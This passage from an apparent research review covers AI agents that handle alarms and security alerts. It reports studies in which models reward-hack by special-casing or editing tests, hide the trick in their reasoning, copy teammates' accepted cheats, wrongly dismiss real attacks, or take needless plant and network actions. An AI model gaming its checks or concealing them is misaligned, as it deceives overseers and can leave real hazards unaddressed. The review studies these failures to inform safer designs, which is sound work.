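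GPT-5, the most capable of the eight models, cheated on 76% of the repairs with one changed answer but on only 2.9% of the puzzles altered in the same way. The kind of task therefore matters a great deal. On repairs with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

Those models are now more than a year old. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave altered puzzles to three Claude 5.5 models. Sonnet cheated on 21.7% of them, Opus on 2.8% and Haiku on 1.7%. All the cheats were special cases, and none left an edited test behind. Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats before Ghosh asked for a final report, but when asked, the three models disclosed the special case in all 55. This supports making an alarm agent explain every dismissal, though reinforcement learning can produce models whose explanations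 are much less reliable.

Cheating also didn't build up gradually, the way people's distrust of an alarm does. In 16 of the 55 cases, the agent wrote the special case before it had run any test, and more failures in a row did not make cheating more likely. The agents seem to have read the test, found that it contradicted the task and got around it straight away.

If an agent cheats because it has no other way to finish a task, giving it another way should reduce cheating. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this with eight models on nine problems whose tests had known defects. Agents were given a tool for reporting a faulty test to an independent authority, a written policy against cheating, or both. The baseline cheating rate of 23.6% overstates how common cheating is, because Gomez left out six other models that cheated too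 rarely to be worth testing further. The agents almost never cheated on nine comparison problems with correct tests.

The table compares these remedies with two that Ghosh tested and several from ImpossibleBench. The ImpossibleBench figures come from tasks with contradictory tests.

| Study | What the researchers added | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Stricter instructions, GPT-5 on puzzles | 92% | 1% |
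| Zhong and colleagues | Stricter instructions, GPT-5 on repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Option to stop and call a human, GPT-5 on repairs | 54% | 9% |
| Ghosh | Notice that a person will review the work, Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 10% |
| Ghosh | One sentence forbidding special cases, Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 2% |
| Gomez | Reporting tool, eight models | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Gomez | Written policy, eight models | 23.6% | 9.7% |
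| Gomez | Reporting tool and policy, eight models | 23.6% | 5.3% |

These effects are large for such simple changes, but they vary by model. The option to call a human did much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for GPT-5. With both the tool and the policy, only two of Gomez's eight models, both Gemini, still cheated. The combination cut hard-coded answers from 50 to 4, but it cut edits to the test files, the closest equivalent to changing an alarm limit, only from 35 to 15. Agents solved about as many problems as before, so they were not using the reporting tool as an excuse to give up.

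Zhong and colleagues also found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but honest performance fell too. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from writing code that special-cased them. Similarly, an agent without permission to change a plant's alarm limits could still dismiss every alarm.

### Training on a flawed reward

ImpossibleBench and the later studies like it measured finished models, so they do not establish that rewards taught those models to cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, did the training themselves. They built on work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found in 2025 that reinforcement learning can bring out tricks a model already knows. (Reinforcement learning rewards a model for some outcomes so that it produces them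 more often.)

Hu and colleagues first trained four small open models on documents about the testing environment, including its weaknesses. They then rewarded the models for passing the tests on 1,461 hard programming problems. A stricter check, which did not affect the reward, measured whether the code worked. In all four models, the share of solutions that passed the rewarded tests rose above the share that passed the stricter check, and known tricks explained most of the gap.

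This is closer to ignoring a real alarm than the experiments with wrong tests are. The confirmed cheats all failed the strict check, so the models had learned to silence tests that had correctly failed their code. In separate runs, the researchers described the tricks in the instructions and, in some versions, prohibited them. The prohibitions delayed cheating and made it less common but did not prevent it.

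The models' written reasoning also hid the trick, or presented it as legitimate, in about 30% of cheats by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by Llama and Gemma, although nothing in the reward favoured concealment. Ghosh's agents had disclosed every special case when asked. The two experiments measured different things, since Ghosh's asked for a report and the other examined reasoning written before the cheat. Together, though, they suggest that an agent's explanation should not be the only check on its dismissals.

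A habit learned in training may also depend on the wording of the instructions. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time while their training instructions included a particular extra sentence. When the researchers removed that sentence at test time, the cheating almost disappeared. This is encouraging for the remedy they were studying, but a test of an alarm agent could miss a habit if the test instructions differ from those used in the plant.

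The rates at which agents silenced tests in these experiments may not hold for ordinary coding agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of 6,582 proposed code changes that agents had helped to write and 3,122 written by people alone. The agent-supported changes more often added tests, while the human ones more often modified or deleted them. Many of those deletions may have been appropriate, and the comparison would not detect a special case hidden in the code, but it gives no sign that agents are deleting tests in bulk. Reward hacking in commercial training can also take forms that don't involve silencing tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, identifies a recurring problem in which agents found a published fix and used it to build their own, which then passed the tests.

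There is little evidence on how rewards affect agents' handling of alerts. In the security experiment mentioned earlier, from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, reward-trained models wrongly closed alerts for more unfamiliar attacks than the model they started from. This shows that training on rewards can make wrongful dismissals more common, but the models may have generalized badly rather than learned to game their score. Anthropic's 2025 test, in which models could cancel an emergency alert, tested deliberate action in a contrived setting, not a learned habit.

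### Copying what analysts did

The most direct evidence on alerts comes from Sophos, a security company that monitors other organizations' computers. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe a system that predicts what an analyst would do with a new alert. It bases its predictions mainly on what analysts have done with similar alerts, both recently and over the longer term. Alerts count as similar if they report the same kind of attack or if they involve the same user or machine at the same customer.

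The researchers trained and evaluated the system on 1.2 million alerts, of which analysts had investigated about 13%. The system can close an alert before any analyst sees it if an investigation seems unlikely enough. In six months of live use, it closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

The system's training labels have the weakness described earlier for plant logs, because an alert is labeled "benign" when a Sophos analyst decides not to investigate it immediately. If the false-negative rate relies on the same labels, the system's dismissal of an attack would count as correct whenever the analyst had dismissed it too.

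Sophos has therefore shown that a system can learn from past dismissals to dismiss real alerts on a large scale. It has not shown that the system learned many mistaken dismissals, and the low reported error rate is some evidence that it did not. The system learned this habit by design, since it was built to copy analysts.

The system's inputs include analysts' recent decisions, so it can correct mistakes without retraining when analysts start to find attacks among alerts of a certain kind. But analysts make no decisions about the alerts it closes. If it came to close every alert of one kind, a correction would probably have to come from a related alert, such as a confirmed attack on the same user account. Similarly, if a version used in a plant learned to close a vessel's high-pressure alarm, correcting it might depend on somebody investigating a different alarm on that vessel.

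Errors in training data can make a model dismiss real alerts, as Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) found when they fine-tuned one on skewed data in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*.

An agent can also reproduce analysts' routines without learning from their records. For *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026) worked as entry-level analysts in a university's security centre and wrote the routine into an agent's instructions. The agent gathered the logs, judged the alert and drafted a report, which cut the time per case by about 40%. But the trial covered only eight cases, and the people who built the agent also tested it. They plan to add learning from past cases later.

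Banstola and colleagues describe only one misjudgment, a false alarm. The agent reported an attack because it relied too heavily on the alert's description and the sender's poor reputation. After an analyst told it to look at the network traffic, it found an ordinary request for an image file. The agent's instructions advised it to question whether an alert matches what happened, which is sensible for an analyst who checks. But an instruction that called a certain alert noisy could make an agent habitually dismiss that alert without any learning.

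Some software agents are designed to suppress warnings. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) sorts warnings from code-analysis tools into true and false ones, then tries to fix the code for the true ones and suppresses the false ones. It can suppress a warning by adding a comment that silences every warning on that line of code. In a plant, this would be like suppressing all of a transmitter's alarms because one was false. The agent has not learned to suppress warnings from experience. Its mistakes could still last longer than a wrong dismissal, because the comment stays in the code.

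### Repeating decisions from memory

Sophos's system learned from people's decisions, but an agent with a memory can also learn from its own. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, agents tended to produce a similar answer, whether or not the stored answer was right. If the agent then stores the new answer, a mistake can spread to later tasks.

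The experiments tested three agents, each with several rules for what to store. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. The figures are the percentages of tasks each agent got right.

| Agent's task | Starting examples only | Store every result | Store only correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about medical records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 38.9% |
| Predicting a car's path | 40.5% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
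| Identifying attacks in network traffic | 60.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

The first two agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. The general finding that agents repeat their mistakes is well supported in this study, but the harm to the third agent, whose work is closest to handling alarms, was negligible, at about three cases in 1,200.

An alarm agent might do worse than these figures suggest. The researchers checked results against known answers, but nobody has a known answer for an alarm that the agent dismissed without checking. When they used a language model as the judge instead, the driving agent scored 37.0%, still below the 40.5% it scored with only its starting examples.

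An agent's memory can hold general rules, such as "this transmitter is noisy", as well as individual decisions. Deleting such a rule may not get rid of it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a mistaken rule influences an agent's actions, and the agent then infers the same rule from the record of those actions. The evidence for this cycle is a statistical association between earlier and later rules, which does not prove that the old rules caused the new ones.

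Their test of a remedy is stronger. The agents kept records of their actions and the results, worked out a new rule from them when needed, and discarded it after use. This beat keeping the rules in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. The tasks were simulated household chores and online shopping, in which the agent learns whether it succeeded. An alarm agent could also make each decision from its records, though records of unchecked dismissals might lead it back to the old rule.

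### Catching a habit from another agent

Plants may eventually have several agents that read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when one agent in a group cheats. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each beforehand, with 20,111 agent sessions in total. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench puzzles that each had one wrong test, and their instructions prohibited special-casing. In most of the experiments, they could open a shared file of their teammates' code, often labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not.

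Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a single accepted cheat to the file raised cheating from 44% to 96% for the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. The 44% starting rate is probably so high because these agents' instructions said that work passing the tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that statement without seeing any teammate's work, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read it.

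Rejecting a cheat gave only weak protection against copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the cheat was marked as accepted. After a warning about the wrong test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted.

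The effect was narrower in some other conditions. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes (39% compared with 32%). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Most of the sessions used a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the wrong test in all 84 cases.

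Models' resistance to copying cheats seems to depend on the task, so choosing a model that did well in one experiment is not a reliable safeguard. When Hu and colleagues showed agents ten passing solutions from a model they had trained to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 used the same trick in 85% of its own solutions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The rate for Opus 4.7 was 19% when the solutions came from another trained model that used a different trick. Code review reduced how many cheats got through, but separate reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

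Vaid offers two explanations for the spread. The first is that a teammate's cheat may show an agent a method it hadn't thought of, which would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats. This should matter less in a plant, because an alarm agent already knows how to dismiss an alarm. The second explanation is that agents take an accepted cheat as permission. This could happen in a plant too, because an alarm log may mark a dismissed alarm as "closed" whether or not anyone checked it, and another agent might take that status as approval. Nobody appears to have tested this with alarms.

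## Tests of agents that judge alerts and run simulated plants

An agent can dismiss real alerts even if it hasn't learned to do so from rewards, records or other agents. In several tests from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave already trained language models security alerts, code warnings or simulated chemical plants to handle, and compared their decisions with known answers. The agents that judged alerts dismissed many real attacks and flaws. Those that could change a network or a plant more often made the opposite mistake, acting when they should have waited.

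### Security alerts with known answers

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack. Detection rules raise alerts as the recording plays. The researchers gave an agent 1,247 of these alerts, one at a time, of which 225 came from the attack. For each alert, the agent could choose what to search for in the surrounding logs, and then had to escalate the alert to a human analyst or dismiss it.

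All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, an older model from April 2025. They differed only in how the researchers organized the work.

| How the agent worked | Attacks it dismissed |
|---|---|
| Up to three searches, then a decision | 40.4% |
| Searching step by step, with each result guiding the next search | About 52% |
| Three step-by-step investigations and a majority vote | 54.2% |
| Investigating, then reviewing and revising its own decision | About 51% |
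| Investigating, then writing and answering checking questions | 70.2% |

Attacks made up 18.0% of the alerts, but the agents escalated only 8.5% to 14.0% of all alerts. The agent that wrote checking questions processed more than six times as much text per alert as the simplest agent, but missed 67 more attacks.

### What the agents did before dismissing an attack

The researchers reviewed all 6,235 investigations. The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6% of attacks when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For the simplest agent, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Dismissal rates for benign alerts were almost the same whether or not the searches found anything.

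An empty search shows only that the search found nothing. Dismissing an alert on that basis is like asking for the second gauge's reading on the vessel with the high-pressure alarm, getting no reply, and assuming it reads 8 bar. Across the five methods, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without finding a single record, and 211 of those were attacks. That is 18.4%, about the same as the share of attacks in the whole sample, so these dismissals were no more accurate than dismissing alerts at random.

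Empty searches can't fully explain the missed attacks, because in 391 of the 602 cases at least one search had returned something. Some attacks may also leave few traces, which would make searches come back empty and also make the decision harder.

Two of the agents reviewed their own decisions, and both did worse afterwards. The one that wrote checking questions changed 157 decisions, fixing 25 mistakes and introducing 132 new ones, and the attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. The self-revising agent fixed 16 mistakes and introduced 79 new ones. Most of the new ones were overcautious, and its needless escalations rose from 8 to 65. In 74 of its 95 changes, it had found no new records and only reinterpreted the old ones. Asking an alarm agent whether it is sure may therefore do little good unless it also has to look at new evidence.

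Dismissing an alert ends its review, so a dismissal should require at least as much checking as an escalation. But the agents made roughly the same number of searches before both, and four of the five had found less before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. The step-by-step agent averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. People in the chemical-plant experiments of Manzey and colleagues showed the opposite pattern.

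The five agents also often disagreed. At least one of them escalated 199 of the 225 attacks, but all five escalated only 32. Escalating an alert whenever any agent did would have missed 11.6% of attacks and sent analysts 143 benign alerts. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system with a similar rule: it escalates an alert if any one of its specialized workflows does. The paper reports a lower false-positive rate than a single agent's (14.2% instead of 24.9%), but not the share of attacks missed, which such a rule should reduce.

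### Asking for more evidence before a dismissal

The ALERT-BENCH researchers used their findings to design a system called AIDA, in which three roles for the language model and one ordinary program share the work on each alert:

1. The Strategist decides what to look for, and the program runs the searches. It records an empty search differently from one that failed to run.
2. The Strategist commits itself in writing to a verdict and cites its evidence.
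3. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
4. The Judge either decides or asks for more searches. There can be three rounds in all.

The Judge can escalate an alert only if it has concrete evidence of an attack. It can dismiss one if it has evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing the alert. Under its instructions, failing to find related events is not enough by itself for a dismissal. In practice, AIDA averaged 4.79 searches before a dismissal and 2.27 before an escalation.

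On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the attacks (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Twelve of those escalations were needless. AIDA cost about 11 cents an alert.

This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. A filter that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, with five missed attack alerts and no needless escalations. The agents couldn't have discovered this pattern, since they judged each alert separately and never learned the outcome. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from scans of the web server.

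The debate between the roles probably wasn't the reason the system caught the attacks, either. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same share as the full system. Adding the Adversary and the Judge mainly reduced needless escalations. In the main test, the Judge likewise overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of them needless escalations.

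The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of this result. They describe dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and include a warning that when an attacker is scanning a system, the alert's own text may be the only evidence. Nearly all of the attacks in this test were scans, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. Still, AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attacks in a second recording with a different mix of attacks. For the one it missed, the search returned only the alert itself, so all three roles had the same incomplete evidence, and they agreed to dismiss the alert.

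Not all other models benefited from AIDA's instructions and structure. Using both, a small Llama model caught only 9% of the attacks. Gemma4 31B caught every attack, but more than a third of its escalations were benign.

AIDA wrongly escalated only 1.2% of benign alerts, but that low rate would also be less reassuring in ordinary use. In the security centre mentioned earlier, one alert in 10,000 was a true attack. With the same error rates, fewer than one in 100 of AIDA's escalations there would be real, which would give analysts some reason to start ignoring it.

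Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* summarizes a Norwegian study in which the workflow around the model made an even bigger difference. Four models that received an alert and a summary of the logs caught none of the attacks. When the same models followed a set procedure with a short list of permitted searches, they caught an average of 93%. GPT-5-mini caught every attack, but it also marked every benign case as uncertain, so a person would have had to review them all. The study used only one attack scenario.

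### False warnings removed, and real flaws with them

Code scanners, which check software for possible security flaws without running it, also produce nuisance alarms, since most of what they flag turns out to be harmless. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested whether agents could filter these warnings, using 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a deliberate flaw. At least one of four scanners had flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. The best combination, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, cut this to 6.3%.

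Xiong and Zhang then gave the same agent the programs with real flaws, and it dismissed 314 of 1,411, or 22%.

The losses were uneven across categories. The agent dismissed fewer than 3% of the flaws that let an attacker inject commands or database queries, which it could find by tracing an input through the code. But it dismissed 77% of the flaws in encryption and 84.5% of those in hashing, a way of turning data into a fixed-length code. Four of the 11 categories account for about 289 of the 314 losses. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent took these warnings for advice on best practice, or assumed that the program had protections it lacked. An average false-negative rate can therefore be low even when an agent dismisses most of the real alarms in one class. A plant would need a separate rate for each class, such as gas detectors or high-level alarms.

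The trade-off was worse on 50 warnings from real Java projects. The OpenHands agent, running GPT-5, removed 93.3% of the false warnings, the highest share of any combination of agent and model, but it also dismissed 12 real flaws and kept only 6. With DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands dismissed no real flaws but removed just 39% of the false warnings. These samples are small, and one person labelled most of them, but they show why removing a large share of false warnings is a poor reason to trust an agent.

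SWE-agent with Sonnet 4 did much better on 50 warnings about newer C and C++ programs. It removed 21 of the 22 false warnings and dismissed one of the 28 real flaws. Xiong and Zhang then let it open only the file each warning was about. It failed on 26 cases it had previously got right, answering "unknown" in all of them. That is a much safer response to missing evidence than the dismissals in ALERT-BENCH, where the agents had only two answers to choose from.

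### Agents that contained too much

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) puts an agent in charge of stopping a simulated break-in. The attacker starts with a phishing email and works towards stealing data over as many as 15 steps. The agent can read logs, emails and alerts, and it can contain the attack by isolating a machine, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account. Four models each played 40 episodes.

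| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also shut down machines and accounts that were not involved. They checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions.

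The middle column makes the agents look somewhat worse than they were, because it counts an episode even if the agent took only one mistaken action. Overall, the agents took about four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. Every episode included a real attack, so an agent could also do too little. Sonnet 4.5, which Barnes rates as partly calibrated, took no containment action in 37.5% of the episodes.

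The scoring rewards over-reaction. A correct containment earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, up to a cap, while letting the attack continue carries no penalty. Ignoring the cap and a small deduction for each step, an agent gains on average by acting against any target that is more than one-third likely to be the right one. Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest episodes with a wrong containment and also the lowest score. Barnes didn't train these four models on the score, so it cannot explain their behaviour, but a model trained on it could learn bad behaviour. A small model that Barnes trained this way in a preliminary trial took wrong containment actions in 70% of episodes. There is no figure for the same model before training, so the score may not be the cause.

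### Needless interventions in a simulated plant

Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, had language models supervise the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since the 1990s to compare control methods. Ordinary controllers hold each flow, level and temperature near its target, and the model oversees them. It receives a summary of the plant when a new alarm sounds, and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run.

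Each time, the model names the likely fault and chooses one action. It can change a target, switch on extra control loops that engineers have prepared, run a fixed procedure such as cutting production by 25%, shut the plant down, or do nothing. Software screens each proposal. Before allowing changes to targets or control loops, it simulates their effects over the next six hours.

In five of the 13 scenarios, the ordinary controllers could cope alone, so the right decision was to do nothing. Four model configurations ran each of these scenarios three times and intervened in 40 of the 60 episodes. Claude Sonnet 5 intervened in 9 of 15 episodes at high reasoning effort and 7 of 15 at low effort. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each intervened in 12 of 15.

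The models had good reason not to intervene. Their instructions were to leave self-correcting disturbances alone, and the summary included a forecast of the next six hours if they did nothing. That forecast was better than any real plant could have, because it came from the same simulator and accounted for the disturbance.

One of the 40 needless interventions tripped the plant. In that case, GLM-5.2 responded to an ordinary variation in the feed with five actions in less than six hours. The software check, which assessed each action separately and looked no more than six hours ahead, passed all five. Together, the actions set off a slow surge that drained one of the vessels, and the plant tripped at 16.5 hours.

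The models named a correct cause in 124 of the 156 episodes, but in 53 of those they later abandoned it, at least for a while. In one run, GLM-5.2 recognized a change in the composition of the feed and switched on the right control loops. Half an hour later it wrongly decided that the plant was losing feed, and its next moves led to a trip. An agent that handles alarms could err in the other direction, by correctly treating an alarm as real at first and then dismissing it without new evidence.

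In one scenario from the same study, the plant was supposed to switch to a different grade of product, but its ordinary controllers could not complete the switch alone. Sonnet 5 took no action in any of the three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. The summary had given the target and the measured value as separate numbers. When Alhazmi added a line stating the difference, Sonnet 5 acted in all three runs and reduced the error to 0.2 points. The model could have calculated the difference itself but apparently didn't treat it as a problem until the summary stated it. This is some evidence that the way a plant displays a condition can determine whether an agent responds to it.

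The models had no advantage over older methods in preventing trips. The plant tripped in 15 of 39 episodes with the ordinary controllers, and in none, one or two with each model configuration. But a full set of conventional automatic controls never tripped it, never intervened needlessly, and made more product than any of the models. A script of nine alarm-response rules also avoided every trip. The models were much better than the script at naming the cause. Sonnet 5 at high effort ended with the right diagnosis in 26 of 39 episodes, compared with 3 for the script.

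Alhazmi recommends a gate that blocks any action while the forecast stays within limits, instead of relying on instructions to show restraint. In a small pilot on four scenarios, a cautious version of such a gate cut the share of time the plant ran without handing over to an operator from 100% to 41%. Restraint therefore also has a drawback, although it may be acceptable in a plant with a competent operator on shift.

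### Checking a plan before the agent carries it out

The simulated plant in *OperAItor* makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. It has 20 fault scenarios, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. Without an agent, 18 of them stop the plant. The agent can change targets and production rates, start a standby pump, operate some auxiliary equipment, or do nothing. The researchers compared several ways of checking the agent's plan.

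With no check, any valid command went through. With a model as judge, a second call to the same language model had to approve the plan. Under fixed rules, the agent had to submit a record that named the hazard, followed the operating procedure and cited evidence from the plant's data. The agent's own diagnosis did not count as evidence. A simulation check ran the plan on a copy of the plant for 30 minutes, and the last version combined this kind of simulation with the fixed rules. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, that ended in a plant stop.

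| Model | No check | Model as judge | Fixed rules | Simulation | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding only at new events | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 7 | 12 | 9 |

The researchers ran each case only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. Using the model as a judge was the least convincing check. It reduced stops by one in one row and increased them in two others. A judge that is the same model as the agent may well repeat the agent's mistakes. Fixed rules made the largest difference, which was for the weakest model, but did little for Qwen and Mistral.

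Llama improved partly because it acted more. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the unchecked Llama agent did nothing, although starting the standby pump would normally have kept the plant running. Under the fixed rules, it started the pump within two and a half minutes. The researchers think filling in the required record may have guided the model towards a usable command, but the versions also differed in how the agent planned and what feedback it received.

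Some of the actions were harmful. When a drum was leaking, the unchecked GPT-5 nano agent lowered the target for the drum's level, which drew out more liquid. The plant tripped at about 23 minutes, half the time it would have taken with no agent.

In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, the researchers found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within safe limits. Their reference policy escalated, but the agents' command list has no option for calling a person. If the judge or the rules reject every plan, the agent does nothing new. These checks make inaction the safe default, whereas AIDA treats a dismissal as the decision that needs the most support. AIDA's approach is better when an alarm is real, and plants can use alarm rationalization to put such a requirement in writing.

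Slow checks also had an unfair advantage, because the simulated clock stopped while the agent decided. In a working plant, the fault would have continued to develop. When GPT-5 nano decided only at new events, the simulation check took about two minutes per decision and the fixed rules took 28 seconds. With the other models, the simulation check took up to almost seven minutes.

### Why the mistakes ran in opposite directions

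The tests differed in how often a response was the right decision, and in what a response could be.

| Test | Cases that called for a response | Ways to respond |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH | 18% of alerts | Pass the alert to an analyst |
| Xiong and Zhang, small Java programs | 52% of programs | Report a real flaw |
| Barnes | Every episode | Isolate, block or reset something, or file a report |
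| Alhazmi | 24 of 39 episodes | Change the plant's operation or shut it down |
| *OperAItor* | 18 of 20 scenarios | Change the plant's operation |

Base rates probably had a limited direct effect on the results, because an agent that sees one alert at a time and never learns the outcome cannot know what share of the alerts is real. It may still have learned in training to expect false alerts, since a lot of writing about security says that most alerts are false. The base rate does determine which mistakes a test can reveal. An agent has many chances to be right by dismissing alerts in a set that is four-fifths benign, but few chances to show restraint in a set of plant faults that nearly all need a response.

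The available actions seem more important. An agent that is unsure about a security alert can hand it to an analyst with little trouble to anyone. In the main plant tests, an agent had no way to ask an operator to check a worrying pressure reading. It could only change the plant or wait, and the models often made a change. A command for calling the supervisor might replace many of the needless interventions with needless calls, which would be safer for the plant but tiring for the supervisor.

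The prompts also encouraged different behavior. Barnes's prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have suggested to the agent that it ought to use them. AIDA's instructions stressed the danger of wrongly dismissing an alert, and this apparently worked. Stressing restraint in Alhazmi's instructions did not work.

Part of the contrast comes from different ways of counting. ALERT-BENCH scores each alert, but Alhazmi counts an episode as a needless intervention if the model acts even once in up to 12 decisions. A model with a 9% chance of acting needlessly at each of 12 decisions would do so at least once in about two-thirds of episodes, the rate Alhazmi found. The self-revising agent in ALERT-BENCH needlessly escalated 6.4% of benign alerts. This is a rough comparison because decisions within a run are not independent, but the gap between the two kinds of agent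 may be smaller than Alhazmi's 40 out of 60 makes it look.

Any system that has to respond to an alarm by changing the plant will sometimes make unnecessary changes, whether or not it uses a language model. Alhazmi's script of nine rules intervened needlessly in 4 of 15 episodes, and in 78 of 135 in a larger set of scenarios.

### Dismissal without shelving or learning

None of these five tests appears to let an agent shelve an alarm. The security agents give a verdict or contain an attack, and Alhazmi's agents have no action that affects the alarms. The agents in *OperAItor* can acknowledge alarms and ask to reset some interlocks once conditions return to normal. They can't change the limits at which the interlocks trip, and they have no command for shelving. The tests therefore measure dismissal and provide no evidence on whether an agent that could suppress an alarm would do so.

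The tests also don't show how an agent changes as it learns. Barnes's trial with a small model reports only the result after training, and the other agents used finished models that carried nothing over from one case to the next. Those agents wrongly dismissed alerts because they misjudged them, not because they had formed a habit. Misjudgments are easier to fix, since better instructions and more evidence greatly reduced them in ALERT-BENCH, but the same fixes might not work on an agent that has dismissed the same alarm forty times.

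Newer models may do better on these tests. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 all date from 2025, and most of the models in *OperAItor* were small enough to run on a single graphics card. The models Alhazmi tested were more recent, but they still intervened in two-thirds of the episodes that needed no action.

The missing experiment would not be hard to build, because the simulator behind *OperAItor* is public and already has alarms, faults and a command interface. A researcher could add a shelving command and a memory, have one transmitter raise false alarms for a month, and then have it raise a real one.

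## Alarm rationalization and the master alarm database as limits on an agent

An agent that receives an alarm has to judge whether it is real and how much harm would follow if it were real and nobody acted. Process plants try to assess the harm in advance through alarm rationalization, in which people who know the equipment decide which alarms are justified and record what would happen if nobody responded. The plant keeps the results in a master alarm database, which the plant's owner could require an agent to follow.

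### What the review team does

The work starts with an alarm philosophy, a document that sets the site's rules for all its alarms. Nick Sands, a co-chair of the ISA-18.2 committee, explains in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* that it covers responsibilities, performance targets and the methods for the later steps. Without it, the team would have to argue about the rules again for every alarm.

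Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019) recommends a core group of process engineers, control engineers and preferably two operators from different shifts. Safety, environmental and maintenance specialists join when needed. The facilitator should have no responsibility for the part of the plant under review.

The team looks at every measurement and device in the control system, including those without an alarm, in case one is missing. Emerson tests each alarm against five keywords:

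- Abnormal: something unexpected or unplanned has happened.
- Consequences: harm or loss is possible if nobody acts.
- Action: the operator can and must do something, and has time to do it.
- Relevant: the operator can understand the alarm and needs it in the plant's current state.
- Unique: no other alarm reports the same condition.

An alarm that fails any of these is a candidate for deletion. Under the action test, Emerson does not count acknowledging the alarm, watching the control system deal with it or writing in the logbook as a response, because none of these affects the problem. By that standard, an agent that only acknowledges an alarm and writes a careful note about it has not responded.

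The consequence considered in alarm rationalization is the one the operator can prevent, which may be much milder than the worst possible one. Sands says engineers design a safety interlock against the worst case, but if the interlock has already tripped and the operator can do nothing more, the message about the trip may not need to be an alarm.

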